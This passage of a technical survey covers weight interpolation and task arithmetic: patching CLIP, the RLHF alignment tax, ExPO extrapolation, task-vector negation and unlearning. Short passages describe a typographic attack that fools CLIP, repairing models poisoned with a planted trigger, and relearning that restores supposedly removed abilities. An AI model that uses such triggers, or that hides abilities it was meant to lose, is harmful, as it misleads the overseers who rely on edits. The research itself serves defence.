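Ilharco and colleagues chose nine datasets on which training a last layer beat zero-shot CLIP by more than 10 points. The datasets cover car models, surface textures, traffic signs, handwritten digits, house numbers, scenes, distances in driving photographs and two kinds of satellite image. They patched CLIP ViT-L/14 on each dataset separately. Accuracy on the new task rose by 15 to 60 points, while ImageNet accuracy fell by less than one point each time. Real networks can therefore do better than the invented one, where even a 30-point gain came with a 2.5-point loss.

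Nobody can test a general model on everything it can do, so it matters whether one old task can stand in for the others. Ilharco and colleagues repeated the experiment with four other datasets in place of ImageNet and got similar results. An α chosen with one of these datasets worked nearly as well for the rest. But all five datasets consist mainly of photographs of everyday objects, animals or food, so the results are only weak evidence about abilities further from ImageNet, such as reading text in a picture.

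In the WiSE-FT experiments, early stopping, lower learning rates and penalties on distance from θ0 gave worse trade-offs than interpolation. In the patching experiments, interpolation reproduced the trade-offs of these methods, so its main advantage here is that trying another α requires no further training.

Patching works better on larger models. Ilharco and colleagues measured this by comparing one mix with two specialists, each using whatever α was best for its own task:

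½[max over α of Acc_old + max over α of Acc_new] − ½ max over α of [Acc_old + Acc_new]

In the invented example, the old-task specialist loses nothing and the new-task specialist gains 40 points, so together they average a gain of 20. The best single mix averages a gain of 16, a shortfall of 4 points. The shortfall was smaller for larger CLIP models, probably because fine-tuning changed them less, both in the direction of their weights and in their internal signals. Architecture also mattered, since patching was less effective on ResNets than on vision transformers of similar size.

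### Several tasks in sequence or together

Ilharco and colleagues compared three ways of adding all nine tasks to one model. One of them, joint patching, fine-tunes on the combined data and interpolates once. For ViT-L/14, this raised combined accuracy, which gives the new tasks and ImageNet equal weight, by 15.8 points over the original model, 0.5 points short of using a separate specialist for each task. A patched ViT-B/32 beat the unpatched ViT-L/14 by 6.1 points, although the larger model needs 12 times as much computation.

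Sequential patching adds one task at a time, starting each round from the last patched model. It suits developers who receive datasets one after another, but each round can reduce accuracy on tasks added earlier. With ViT-B/32, fine-tuning on the tasks in turn without interpolation left combined accuracy 4.6 points below the original model's, while interpolating after each round raised it to 11 points above. For larger models, sequential patching came close to the accuracy of joint patching.

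Parallel patching fine-tunes a separate copy on each task and then mixes the average of the copies with θ0. It did worst of the three, though it still improved on the original model. The formulas suggest one reason. If τ_i is the task vector from fine-tuning on task i, the final weights are

sequential: θ0 + α_1τ_1 + α_2τ_2 + … + α_kτ_k

parallel: θ0 + (α/k)(τ_1 + τ_2 + … + τ_k)

With nine tasks and α no greater than 1, the parallel model gets at most a ninth of the weight change from each fine-tuned copy. Sequential patching has no such limit, and each change starts from a model that already contains the earlier ones. Automatically searching for a separate coefficient for each task added only 0.3 to 0.4 points, so weighting the tasks equally was not the main problem.

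### Transfer to related tasks

A patch can also improve tasks it doesn't cover. To test this, Ilharco and colleagues split each dataset's classes into two halves, patched ViT-L/14 on one half and tested it on the other. Accuracy on the unseen half rose for all nine datasets, by 0.8 to 19.4 points. It went from 79.9% to 87.2% on one satellite dataset and from 72.8% to 88.9% on house numbers.

Transfer between datasets was less predictable. Patching on one set of traffic signs raised accuracy on another from 50.6% to 69.8%, and patching on handwritten digits raised accuracy on items of clothing from 67.7% to 70.8%. But patching on one satellite dataset lowered accuracy on another by 1.3 points, the only drop among the eight pairs of datasets.

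Patching also reduced a security weakness in CLIP, which may classify a cat as a dog if someone sticks a note reading "dog" next to it. Ilharco and colleagues digitally added wrong class names to ordinary pictures, patched the model on these pictures, and tested it on 110 real photographs of objects with notes attached. Accuracy on the photographs rose by 41 points, even though the objects belonged to classes that the patch had not covered, while accuracy on ImageNet fell by less than one point. Larger models were easier to fool with such notes before patching, but they also responded better to the patch.

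### Abilities lost in training from human feedback

Language models also lose other abilities when developers train them to produce answers that people prefer, a loss researchers call the alignment tax. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) found a pronounced loss on standard language tasks in OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open language model. Methods that reduced forgetting also tended to reduce the reward from preference training. Averaging the weights from before and after this training gave the best overall trade-off among the methods they compared. They also varied the averaging proportions between layers, which a later section covers.

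Here again, the two models being interpolated have different strengths. The earlier model answers questions and translates well but scores low on human preferences, while the later model scores high on human preferences but does poorly on those tasks.

Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024) made a step back towards the initial weights part of the training itself in *WARP*. Developers usually limit forgetting with a KL penalty, which lowers the reward when the model's output probabilities move away from those of the initial model. A strong penalty also limits how much the model can improve. WARP runs in rounds, and each round averages weights in three ways:

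1. During training, the KL penalty compares the model with a moving average of its own weights, so the point of comparison can move.
2. After training, WARP merges several separately trained copies.
3. It then interpolates the merged model with the weights from which the round began, and uses the result to start the next round.

The last step resembles sequential patching, except that every round trains for the same goal. In experiments with Google's Gemma models, WARP reached higher rewards at the same KL distance from the initial model. KL distance measures forgetting only indirectly, because it tracks how much a model's outputs have changed but not which abilities the change has harmed.

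### Keeping varied reasoning

Fine-tuning can also make a language model less varied. This matters when developers sample many solutions to a problem and then choose among them. If ρ is the chance that one sampled solution to a given problem is right, the chance that at least one of k is right is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − ρ)^k

Suppose model A solves each problem half the time, while model B always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Both have an average pass@1 of 50%. With four attempts per problem, model A reaches 94% and model B stays at 50%.

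Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, found that fine-tuning makes models more likely to repeat the same answers. They trained Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, on 30,000 rephrased mathematics problems for ten epochs. Pass@1 kept rising, but pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, peaked early and then fell for larger k. On the GSM8K word problems, the best pass@2 and pass@4 of any checkpoint were 57% and 67% with a common sampling method. Taking each model's two or four most likely distinct answers would have given 76% and 83%, which shows how much repeated answers lowered the scores.

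To fix this, they averaged the latest checkpoint equally with one saved after the first epoch. Unlike WiSE-FT and PAINT, this method does not use the pretrained model as one of the two endpoints. The early checkpoint has already learned the task and still gives varied answers. The average had a higher pass@1 than the last checkpoint and a higher pass@k than the early one.

For k = 2, the average over all problems has an exact form that shows where the gain comes from:

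average pass@2 = 1 − (average error)² − variance of ρ across problems

Fine-tuning lowers the average error but raises the variance, as problems split into those the model nearly always solves and those it almost never does. Sampling at a higher temperature, which makes unlikely words more likely to be chosen, raises the average error and lowers the variance. In Dang and colleagues' tests, averaging the weights lowered both the average error and the variance.

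The gain also held when a method had to choose one answer. On MATH500, a set of 500 harder problems, Dang and colleagues picked an answer by majority vote or with a separate scoring model, and the averaged Gemma model did 5 to 7% better than the last checkpoint. The averaged model was also a better starting point for reinforcement learning, reaching higher accuracy with less data.

They also tested the idea on competition problems with a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, fine-tuned for five epochs on general reasoning. The growth in pass@k slowed during fine-tuning, but pass@k didn't fall. Averaging the checkpoints from the third and fifth epochs still improved both pass@1 and pass@k on the 2024 AIME competition, but the test is so short that this adds little to the evidence from the smaller models.

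### Rival methods at equal forgetting

Other methods limit forgetting by choosing which weights may change. Huang, Cheng and Wang (2025), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Forgetting-aware Pruning*, keep 10% of the changes from fine-tuning at full strength and undo the rest. Their method, FAPM, ranks each change Δ to a weight W by

|Δ| − mean|W| × |Δ|/|W| = |Δ|(1 − mean|W|/|W|)

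The second form shows that FAPM favours large changes to weights that were already larger than average, whereas interpolation shrinks every change by the same proportion.

The table gives results for Llama3-8B on four fine-tuning tasks. Each cell shows the average score on four tests of general ability, followed by the score on the fine-tuning task.

| Fine-tuning task | Pretrained | Fully fine-tuned | Interpolated | FAPM |
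|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (does one text imply another?) | 62.0 / 81.9 | 14.0 / 89.0 | 43.3 / 88.9 | 62.4 / 89.7 |
| WikiQA (question answering) | 62.0 / 91.3 | 12.4 / 96.6 | 12.6 / 95.8 | 62.9 / 96.4 |
| Winogrande (filling in a blank) | 62.0 / 51.9 | 17.1 / 82.0 | 50.5 / 83.0 | 61.8 / 82.4 |
| MedQA (medical questions) | 62.0 / 55.2 | 45.0 / 63.6 | 53.8 / 64.7 | 61.7 / 64.3 |

Interpolation recovers much of the general score on RTE and Winogrande but almost nothing on WikiQA. For another model, Qwen2-7B, fine-tuned on MedQA, the interpolated version scored lower on general ability (64.8) than both the pretrained (75.6) and fine-tuned (67.5) versions.

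These figures are not a fair test of interpolation, though they look bad for it. Huang and colleagues report one mix per task and do not give its α. Since the mixes score almost the same as the fully fine-tuned models on the tasks, a smaller α might have recovered far more general ability with little loss in task performance. A fair comparison would adjust α until both methods forget equally, then measure which has learned more.

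Zhang, Ren and colleagues made this comparison in *A Tropical Geometry View of Forgetting* (October 2026) for a family of methods called projectors. After each training step, a projector removes the part of the weight change that would most disturb the model's response to old text. An earlier projector, Adam-NSCL, blocks the same directions of weight change for every neuron in a layer. Zhang and colleagues' version treats each neuron separately and protects only its responses to old words that activate it. In their test model, OPT-1.3b, a neuron outputs zero for 96% of words on average, so it needs little protection.

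They fine-tuned one weight matrix in each layer of the model on Wikipedia text. Forgetting is the rise in loss on general text, and learning is the fall in loss on new Wikipedia text, both in nats. A fall of 0.1 nats means the model gives the right next word about 10% more probability. The last column shows an estimate of what interpolation alone achieved at the same level of forgetting, based on the differences that Zhang and colleagues report.

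| Method | Forgetting | Learning | Interpolation alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.268 | 0.588 | – |
| New projector, up to 64 words per neuron | 0.034 | 0.624 | about 0.618 |
| New projector, up to 128 words per neuron | 0.024 | 0.621 | about 0.613 |
| Adam-NSCL, about 259 directions per layer | 0.023 | 0.635 | about 0.612 |

All the projectors learned slightly more than interpolation, including two smaller Adam-NSCL settings that led by 0.001 to 0.003 nats. But the p-values range from 0.13 to 0.88, so chance could easily explain the differences. Each result comes from three training runs, which are too few to show that the methods are equally good. Zhang and colleagues also read the interpolation curve from the evaluation data, which a developer choosing α in advance could not do.

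At the α where forgetting fell to zero, the ordinary fine-tuned model had still learned 0.590 nats, about as much as without interpolation. Combining interpolation with the projectors worked better. When Zhang and colleagues interpolated the projectors' models to zero forgetting, those models had learned 0.027 to 0.043 nats more than the interpolated ordinary model, and each projector's model learned more than the ordinary one in all three runs.

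Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *HyperRepair* that any single set of weights forces a compromise between old and new abilities. They leave the fine-tuned model unchanged and add a small side network with a gate that is meant to open for general questions and close for the new task. On Qwen2.5-7B, the repaired models averaged 61.2 on 15 general tests, compared with 57.0 for FAPM and 63.3 for the original model. Always keeping the gate open raised the general score further but hurt the new task, which supports their argument.

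However, the side network learns from labelled general examples, and on one test the repaired model beat the original by 19 points. Some of its score must therefore come from new learning rather than recovered ability. Tang and colleagues did not include plain interpolation in their main comparison, so it is unclear how much the gate improves on a well-chosen α.

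## Extrapolating past the fine-tuned model and subtracting a task

PAINT and WiSE-FT both look for the best model between the pretrained and fine-tuned weights. With the task vector τ = θ1 − θ0, their formula becomes

θ = (1 − α)θ0 + αθ1 = θ0 + ατ

Interpolation keeps α between 0 and 1, but the sum is also defined outside that range. An α above 1 moves the weights past the fine-tuned model in the same direction, and a negative α moves them from the pretrained model in the opposite direction.

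The squared-distance example from the last section gives a rough idea of what to expect. If fine-tuning gains G points on its own task and loses L points on other tasks, the changes at other values of α are:

| α | Fine-tuned task | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −1.25G | −0.25L |
| 0.5 | +0.75G | −0.25L |
| 1 | +G | −L |
| 1.5 | +0.75G | −2.25L |

Subtracting half the task vector should therefore badly damage performance on the task and do little harm to performance on other tasks. Going past θ1 should make performance worse on all tasks, unless fine-tuning stopped too early.

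### Subtracting a task vector

In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (December 2022), Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues used subtraction, which they call negation, to make models worse at chosen tasks. They fine-tuned CLIP separately on eight of the nine PAINT datasets and subtracted each task vector from the original model. ImageNet was the control task, and they scaled each vector by the largest factor, up to 1, that kept at least 95% of CLIP's original ImageNet accuracy.

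They also fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic online comments and subtracted the resulting change in weights from the original model, allowing perplexity on Wikipedia text to rise by at most 0.5. They then used a separate classifier to count the toxic texts among 1,000 generated by the edited model.

The two main baselines were gradient ascent, which trains on the same examples but raises the loss, and a random vector with the same length as the task vector in each layer. The table gives results for CLIP ViT-L/14 and GPT-2 Large, in percent except for perplexity.

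| Model | Target tasks | ImageNet | Toxic texts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.8 | 75.5 | 4.8 | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on the target | 94.0 | 72.6 | 57 | 16.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 3.9 | 16.3 | 0.0 | over 10¹⁰ |
| Random vector | 60.9 | 72.9 | 4.8 | 16.4 |
| Task vector subtracted | 19.0 | 72.9 | 0.8 | 16.9 |

Subtraction lowered accuracy on the target tasks by 45.8 points and ImageNet accuracy by only 2.6. The random vector lowered ImageNet accuracy just as much but barely affected the targets, so the direction of the change matters, not just its size. Fine-tuning GPT-2 on non-toxic comments, the more obvious way to reduce toxicity, left 1.8% of texts toxic and raised perplexity to 17.2. Subtraction helped smaller models less, and for GPT-2 Small it reduced the share of toxic texts only from 3.7% to 2.5%.

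The comparison with gradient ascent is uneven because Ilharco and colleagues tuned the multiple of the task vector but did not scale the weight change from gradient ascent. When they interpolated between CLIP and the gradient-ascent model, the resulting models gave better trade-offs than subtraction did. An α between 0 and 1 can therefore also make a model forget a task, if θ1 is a model trained to fail at it.

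Results also varied between tasks. Accuracy on traffic signs fell from 50.6% to 6.5%, but accuracy on scenes fell only from 68.3% to 50.8%. Subtraction worked best where fine-tuning had improved accuracy most. If a model already does something well, fine-tuning changes little and the task vector gives a less clear direction to reverse. This limits the method's usefulness, because developers will often want to remove behaviours that a model already shows strongly. Overlap between the scenes and ImageNet doesn't explain the smaller drop on scenes, since removing the overlapping ImageNet classes from the control test made little difference.

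*NegMerge* (2024) reports that subtraction is also sensitive to the fine-tuning settings, and reduces this sensitivity by merging models fine-tuned with many different settings before subtracting.

### Addition and analogy

Adding several task vectors gives one model for several tasks:

θ = θ0 + α(τ1 + τ2 + … + τk)

Adding k task vectors to the pretrained weights, each scaled by α = 1/k, gives a uniform soup. A larger α goes past the soup, which parallel patching could not do. Ilharco and colleagues found that adding two of the eight CLIP task vectors kept, on average, 98.9% of the accuracy of two separate fine-tuned models. The best model with all eight kept 91.2%.

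They suggest that tasks interfere little because their task vectors are nearly perpendicular. The most similar vectors came from related tasks, such as the two satellite datasets. The direction of a task vector settled early in training. For a pair of tasks, vectors saved after a few hundred of the 2,000 training steps gave about the same accuracy as the final ones.

Analogies combine addition and subtraction. If A is to B as C is to D, one can estimate a task vector for D without training on it:

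τ_D ≈ τ_C + (τ_B − τ_A)

For example, suppose a developer wants to classify Yelp reviews as positive or negative but has labels only for Amazon reviews. The developer can fine-tune one copy of T5 to classify Amazon reviews and two more to model the text of the reviews, one for each site. The difference between the weights of the two text models represents the change from Amazon to Yelp. Adding it to the Amazon classifier's task vector raised accuracy on Yelp from 92.3% to 93.0% for T5-base, compared with 93.4% for training on Yelp labels. For T5-large, the gain was only 0.1 points.

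Ilharco and colleagues also applied this to a distribution shift, from photographs to sketches. They divided 125 classes into two groups and estimated the task vector for sketches of one group from photographs of both groups and sketches of the other. This made CLIP 3.4 points more accurate on average across the four possible targets, about as much as labelling a hundred images of the target would have.

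### Weight disentanglement

Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, tested whether task arithmetic works because fine-tuned networks are nearly linear in their weights, an idea described in an earlier section. They applied the ordinary task vectors to CLIP's linear approximation around θ0, the first two terms of the Taylor expansion given in that section. The average accuracy of ViT-L/14 with all eight task vectors added fell from 85.1% to 75.2%, whereas it would have changed little if CLIP were nearly linear over these distances.

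Linearity also does not guarantee that subtracting one task leaves another unchanged. Suppose a model outputs w1x1 + w2x2, and task A has the input (1, 0) and the task vector (1, 0). Subtracting that vector has no effect on task B's output if B's input is (0, 1), but lowers it by 0.5 if B's input is (0.5, 1).

What task arithmetic requires is that each task vector affect only its own task's inputs. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues call this weight disentanglement. For tasks whose inputs don't overlap, it means that

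f(x; θ0 + Σα_tτ_t) = f(x; θ0 + α_iτ_i) if x belongs to task i

f(x; θ0 + Σα_tτ_t) = f(x; θ0) if x belongs to none of the tasks

They measured departures from this by counting how often adding a second task vector changed the model's answers on the first task, and vice versa. For CLIP, few answers changed near θ0, but more changed once both coefficients exceeded 1.

Disentanglement seems to come from pretraining. Copies of an untrained ViT-B/32 reached an average accuracy of 48.5% when each was trained on one of the eight tasks, but adding their task vectors gave 5.5%, about the same as the untrained network's 5.3%.

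The linearized networks had less interference than the ordinary ones, but they were worse at each separate task. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the linear approximation itself, which they call fine-tuning in the tangent space. The table compares the methods for ViT-L/14.

| Method | Eight tasks added | Target after subtraction | ImageNet after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 64.4 | 64.4 | 75.5 |
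| Ordinary fine-tuning | 85.1 | 18.0 | 72.5 |
| Ordinary task vectors, linearized network | 75.2 | 12.1 | 71.8 |
| Fine-tuning in the tangent space | 88.5 | 7.9 | 72.5 |

The linearized network takes more compute to run than the original, so this gives up one of the attractions of weight averaging. It also takes longer to train. Iurada, Ciccone and Tommasi (2025), in *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-Tuning*, measured 34% more time per training step for ViT-L/14 and 90% more for T5-Large. Their alternative keeps the ordinary network but updates only the 1 to 10% of weights to which its outputs are least sensitive. On CLIP, it was about as good at subtraction as tangent-space fine-tuning. Text was harder for every method they tried. On T5-Large, their method lowered accuracy on the target task from 51.7% to 37.2%, while ordinary subtraction lowered it only to 41.5%.

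Later methods have lowered CLIP's target accuracy further. *Escaping Optimization Stagnation* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports 3.6% for ViT-L/14 without labelled data and 2.1% with it, with ImageNet accuracy above 73% in both cases. The method takes repeated steps along the difference between the current model and θ0, with a separate coefficient for each block of weights. Without labels, though, nearly all the improvement comes from an existing penalty on interference, which gave 3.7% by itself.

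### When subtraction provably works

*When Is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves conditions under which task vectors are effective in a simplified one-layer transformer. Each task has two classes, and the label depends on whether a certain pattern or its opposite appears more often in the input. The edited model, θ0 + τ1 + ατ2, is meant to perform well on task 1 and badly on task 2. Let c be the correlation between the two tasks' patterns.

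- If the tasks are unrelated (c = 0), any α of 0 or below works, though the error on task 1 can grow with the size of α.
- If they conflict (c < 0), a negative α works up to a limit, which is tighter for stronger conflicts.
- If they are aligned (c > 0), the theorem offers no negative α that works. It covers only weaker alignment, with α at or slightly above 0.

For unrelated tasks, α = 0 already counts as successful unlearning because θ0 never learned task 2. The theorem therefore shows when a developer can leave task 1 intact, but it doesn't show that subtraction removes an ability the model already has.

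Li and colleagues' test on language is closer to that problem. They trained Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, on two Harry Potter books and *Pride and Prejudice*, then subtracted a task vector for the first Harry Potter book. A score for how closely the model reproduced each text fell by 37% for that book, 35% for the other Harry Potter book and 15% for *Pride and Prejudice*. The subtraction affected the other Harry Potter book almost as much as its target, and it also noticeably damaged the model's reproduction of the unrelated novel.

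*Task Vector Bases* (2025) gives an upper bound on how much subtracting a task can raise the loss on other tasks, and this bound is small if fine-tuning changed the model only a little. *Exploring Nonlinear Pathway in Parameter Space for Machine Unlearning* (2025) argues that neither ordinary nor tangent-space task vectors ensure the disentanglement that clean unlearning needs. These claims are compatible because a small bound on the harm to other tasks still allows some interference.

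### Going past an aligned language model

Going beyond θ1 should help only when fine-tuning didn't move the weights far enough. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, argue that this is common when developers train language models on human preferences, partly because the KL penalty and similar terms keep the model close to its starting point. Their method, ExPO, uses the weights from just before preference training as θ0 and those from just after it as θ1. They chose α, between 1.1 and 1.5, using a reward model's scores on held-out prompts.

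ExPO improved all twelve open models tested, which had 1.8 to 70 billion weights. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 judges each answer against a baseline answer, the average win rate rose by 4.4 points. But the judge tends to prefer longer answers, and the average gain was only 2.1 points after correcting the score for length. Tulu 2 70B had the largest corrected gain, from 21.2% to 25.7%.

A controlled experiment supports the idea that these models had not been trained far enough. Zheng and colleagues trained copies of one 7-billion-weight model on different fractions of the same preference data. The table gives length-corrected win rates.

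| Preference data used | Trained model | With ExPO |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.4 | 16.3 |
| 20% | 12.9 | 21.3 |
| 40% | 14.6 | 16.6 |
| 100% | 17.3 | 20.2 |

The model trained on a fifth of the data gained the most from extrapolation and ended up ahead of the fully trained one. The model trained on 40% gained much less, and Zheng and colleagues suspect that it had learned to write longer answers as a shortcut. Extrapolating even slightly past it made the answers much longer, without a lasting gain in reward. Training with a higher learning rate or for more epochs caused the same problem.

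Extrapolation amplifies everything in the task vector, including spurious features. In the tortoise example from the first section, fine-tuning moved the weights for shell and background from (2, 0) to (3, 4). At α = 1.5 they become (3.5, 6), and the score for the tortoise in the sea, already wrong at −1, falls to −2.5. ExPO's benchmarks don't test for this kind of distribution shift, so its gains are not evidence of greater robustness.

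Whether extrapolation helps also depends on which two models are used. Extrapolating from a base model past its instruction-tuned version made answers worse even at α = 1.1 to 1.5, perhaps because instruction tuning does not directly aim at human preferences. Extrapolating between two instruction-tuned models with the same base gave no benefit when neither had started from the other. If the two models had different bases, the extrapolated model could collapse.

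### Removing a behaviour or hiding it

In 2026, Song and Zheng described model merging, including arithmetic on task vectors, as a mainstream part of language-model development. Some of this work aims to remove harmful behaviour. *Machine Unlearning in Generative AI* (2024) describes SKU, a method that trains a language model on harmful knowledge and then subtracts the resulting change in weights. *Subtract the Corruption* (2025) uses subtraction to repair models trained on corrupted data, such as images with a planted trigger that causes a chosen error. It builds a substitute task vector from new corrupted examples, so the developer doesn't need the original training data. Different random corruptions gave very similar vectors.

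For safety, it matters whether such edits delete a behaviour or only suppress it. The subtraction tests described above can't settle this because they measure the edited model's outputs, but some of the scores suggest that the information is still there. After subtraction, CLIP ViT-L/14 classified 2.7% of MNIST's handwritten digits correctly, while guessing would get about 10% right. A model can do that badly only if its outputs still depend on which digit is in the picture. Wang and colleagues' 2.1% average is also below the roughly 5% that untrained networks score on the same eight tasks.

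The tortoise example shows how this can happen. At α = −0.5 the weights are (1.5, −2), so the model still uses the background, but land now counts as evidence for a sea turtle. It misclassifies an ordinary tortoise on land, with a score of −0.5. It ignores the background only at α = 0.

A stronger test would be to retrain the edited model briefly on part of what it was meant to forget and check whether the rest comes back. *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025) did this with two toy models, though it made them forget through further training instead of subtraction. Relearning one set of examples restored 93% of the original performance on another set in a small classifier, and 73% in a tiny language model. The same kind of recovery may be possible after subtraction, since subtraction shifts the weights along a single direction and adding the task vector back reverses it exactly.

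## Why the average can beat both models under distribution shift

In the squared-distance example from the last two sections, error on the fine-tuned task is lowest at θ1, so no mix can beat the fine-tuned model on that task. But in the CLIP experiments, WiSE-FT beat the fine-tuned model on all seven reference datasets, and on each of the five shifted versions of ImageNet, some mix beat both the pretrained and fine-tuned models. There is still no agreed explanation, and *On Defining Neural Averaging* (2025) describes it as unclear why averaging weights works so well. Several partial explanations start from the different ways the two models can be wrong.

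### A biased model and a noisy one

Suppose a model has a single weight, whose best value is θ*. Pretraining didn't aim at this task, so θ0 misses θ* by a fixed amount b. Fine-tuning does aim at it, but the data contain wrong labels and accidents of sampling, so θ1 misses by a random amount ξ with mean 0 and variance v. The mix then misses by (1 − α)b + αξ. Squaring this and averaging over the possible values of ξ gives

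expected squared error = (1 − α)²b² + α²v

As α rises, the first term falls and the second grows. Their sum is smallest at α = b²/(b² + v), where it equals b²v/(b² + v). This is always less than both b² and v, so the best mix beats both the pretrained and the fine-tuned model.

| b² (pretrained model's error) | v (fine-tuned model's error) | Best α | Error of the best mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
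| 1 | 3 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

A single fine-tuning run is enough for this to hold because the model has millions of weights, each with its own random error, and the total is nearly always close to its average. With one weight, this would hold only on average over many runs.

The model's predictions match some of the CLIP results. If a shift hurts the fine-tuned model more than the pretrained one, the best α, the weight on the fine-tuned model, should fall. It was 0.6 on ImageNet and between 0.2 and 0.3 on ImageNet-R. When one model is far better than the other, the best average should be only slightly better than the stronger model. On the YTBB-Robust video frames, the best average beat the zero-shot model by only 0.2 points.

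But fine-tuning also causes errors that aren't random. A model that has learned to rely on the background will misread every tortoise in the sea in the same direction. If b0 and b1 are the fixed errors of the two models, the formula becomes

expected squared error = [(1 − α)b0 + αb1]² + α²v

With b0 = 1 and b1 = −1, the fixed errors cancel at α = 0.5, but with b0 = b1 = 1, the first term is 1 for every α and no mix beats the pretrained model. The benefit of averaging therefore depends on whether the two models err in the same direction, which the noise argument does not account for.

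### Overadaptation

Hao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Overadaptation in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, worked out the noise argument for models with many weights. Overadaptation is their name for fitting the fine-tuning data too closely, noise included. Their model is linear and has more weights than training examples. Pretraining picks the smallest weights that fit the first task's examples exactly. Fine-tuning then moves the shortest possible distance to weights that fit the second task's examples exactly. The true weights for the two tasks have a large part in common and differ by random amounts. In this case their formula for the error on the second task simplifies to

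error(α) ≈ C + (1 − α)²B + α²V

B comes from the difference between the tasks, and V comes from noise in the fine-tuning labels. C comes from directions in weight space that the fine-tuning examples don't cover, so α has no effect on it. The rest is the same as in the one-weight formula.

Their theorem also covers fine-tuning with a penalty on distance from the pretrained weights, which they use to represent early stopping. Averaging reduces the error on the fine-tuning task further if the penalty is below σ²/(nζ), where σ² is the variance of the label noise, n the number of examples and ζ the variance of the difference between the tasks in each weight. In this theory, averaging therefore helps on the fine-tuning task only by making up for a penalty that was too weak. When the penalty equals σ²/(nζ), averaging still reduces the combined error on both tasks.

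This fits poorly with the WiSE-FT experiments, where distance penalties fell short of the interpolation curve. The theory applies to a real network only if the network stays close to linear in its weights during fine-tuning, and the evidence for that, described in an earlier section, is mixed.

Hao and colleagues also fine-tuned three language models on Dolly, a collection of instructions with answers. GPT-4 then graded the models' replies to the 80 questions of MT-Bench on a scale from 1 to 10.

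| Model | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 5.68 | 6.57 | 6.52 |
| Penalty on the size of the weights | 5.84 | 6.81 | 6.59 |
| The same, averaged with the pretrained model | 5.96 | 7.10 | 6.83 |
| Penalty on distance from the pretrained weights | 5.78 | 6.68 | 6.65 |
| The same, averaged with the pretrained model | 5.85 | 6.84 | 6.89 |

The gains from averaging were small for a test of 80 questions, from 0.07 to 0.29, but all six scores rose. Llama's score also fell quickly when training continued for more epochs, as one would expect if the model was fitting noise. The comparison leaves out an average with the ordinary fine-tuned model, where the gain should be largest according to the theory.

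Neither the theory nor the experiments include a third, shifted distribution. For CLIP, one could count sketches as part of the pretraining task, since its training data contained many drawings. This reasoning wouldn't cover inputs that are new to both models.

Averaging many fine-tuned CLIP models into a soup raised accuracy under shift, and adding the pretrained weights to the soup raised it again. This suggests that random differences between runs are not the whole problem, since averaging the fine-tuned copies would already have removed their effect. Label noise could still be part of the cause, because every copy trained on the same labels.

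### Errors on different images

Wortsman and colleagues compared the predictions of the zero-shot and fine-tuned models rather than their weights. They found many images in both the reference and the shifted data on which the two models disagree and one of them is right.

Suppose that out of 100 images, both models get 60 right, only the zero-shot model gets another 15 right, only the fine-tuned model gets another 10 right, and both get the last 15 wrong. The zero-shot model scores 75 and the fine-tuned model scores 70. If the average keeps their answers wherever they agree, it beats both models if it gets more than 15 of the 25 images that only one model gets right. If it matched the correct model on all 25, it would score 85.

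For the average to agree with the correct model, each model must be more confident where it is better. The margins described earlier suggest this is true, but Wortsman and colleagues measured them on a model with only its last layer fine-tuned.

Lin and colleagues checked what happens when fine-tuning changes every layer. They sorted the images in each test set by which of the three models (zero-shot, fine-tuned and WiSE-FT) classified them correctly. On ImageNet-R, WiSE-FT classified fewer of the images the models disagreed on correctly than the better of the two original models did. The same was true of a second test set, which is ImageNet-A according to the paper's main text and ImageNet-Sketch according to its appendix. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the fine-tuned model's overconfidence. On ImageNet-A, the fine-tuned model was right 37% of the time but had an average confidence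 above 70%, so its wrong predictions often overrode the zero-shot model's correct ones.

WiSE-FT still beat both models on these test sets, so its whole net gain must have come from images that both models got right or both got wrong. Picking the better model can't explain this gain.

### Averaging many runs

For a soup, whose members all come from the same kind of training run, one can describe the gain more exactly. Ramé and colleagues did this for diverse weight averaging (DiWA), the soup of ordinary runs that Model Ratatouille later improved on. They measured error as the squared difference between a model's output and the right answer. For an average of M models, the expected error is

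bias² + variance/M + [(M − 1)/M] × covariance + O(Δ²)

with the first three terms averaged over the test inputs. Bias is the gap between the right answer and the mean output of all possible runs. Variance measures how far single runs stray from that mean, and covariance how far two runs stray together. The last term, which they call locality, grows at most with the square of Δ, the largest distance between a member's weights and the average. It accounts for the difference between averaging weights and averaging outputs.

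Suppose the squared bias is 0.5, the variance is 1 and the covariance is 0.2, and ignore the locality term. One model has an expected error of 1.5, and averaging 20 models reduces it to 0.5 + 0.05 + 0.19 = 0.74. If all 20 models made identical predictions, the covariance would be 1 and the error would stay at 1.5.

Ramé and colleagues connect variance and bias to two kinds of shift. In a diversity shift, the inputs look different, as when a model trained on photographs has to classify art. Training constrains the model less on unfamiliar inputs, so runs disagree more and the variance rises. They prove this for very wide networks, which behave almost linearly in their weights. In a correlation shift, the link between inputs and answers changes, which raises the bias, and averaging does not change the bias. As the formula predicts, averaging did not help on ColoredMNIST, where a digit's color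 correlates with its label in training and the correlation reverses in the test.

Their main results are on the five domain-generalization benchmarks, where diversity shift dominates. The table gives average percent accuracy on unseen domains.

| Method | Last layer at the start | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SWAD, one run | Random | 66.9 |
| DiWA, 20 runs | Random | 66.8 |
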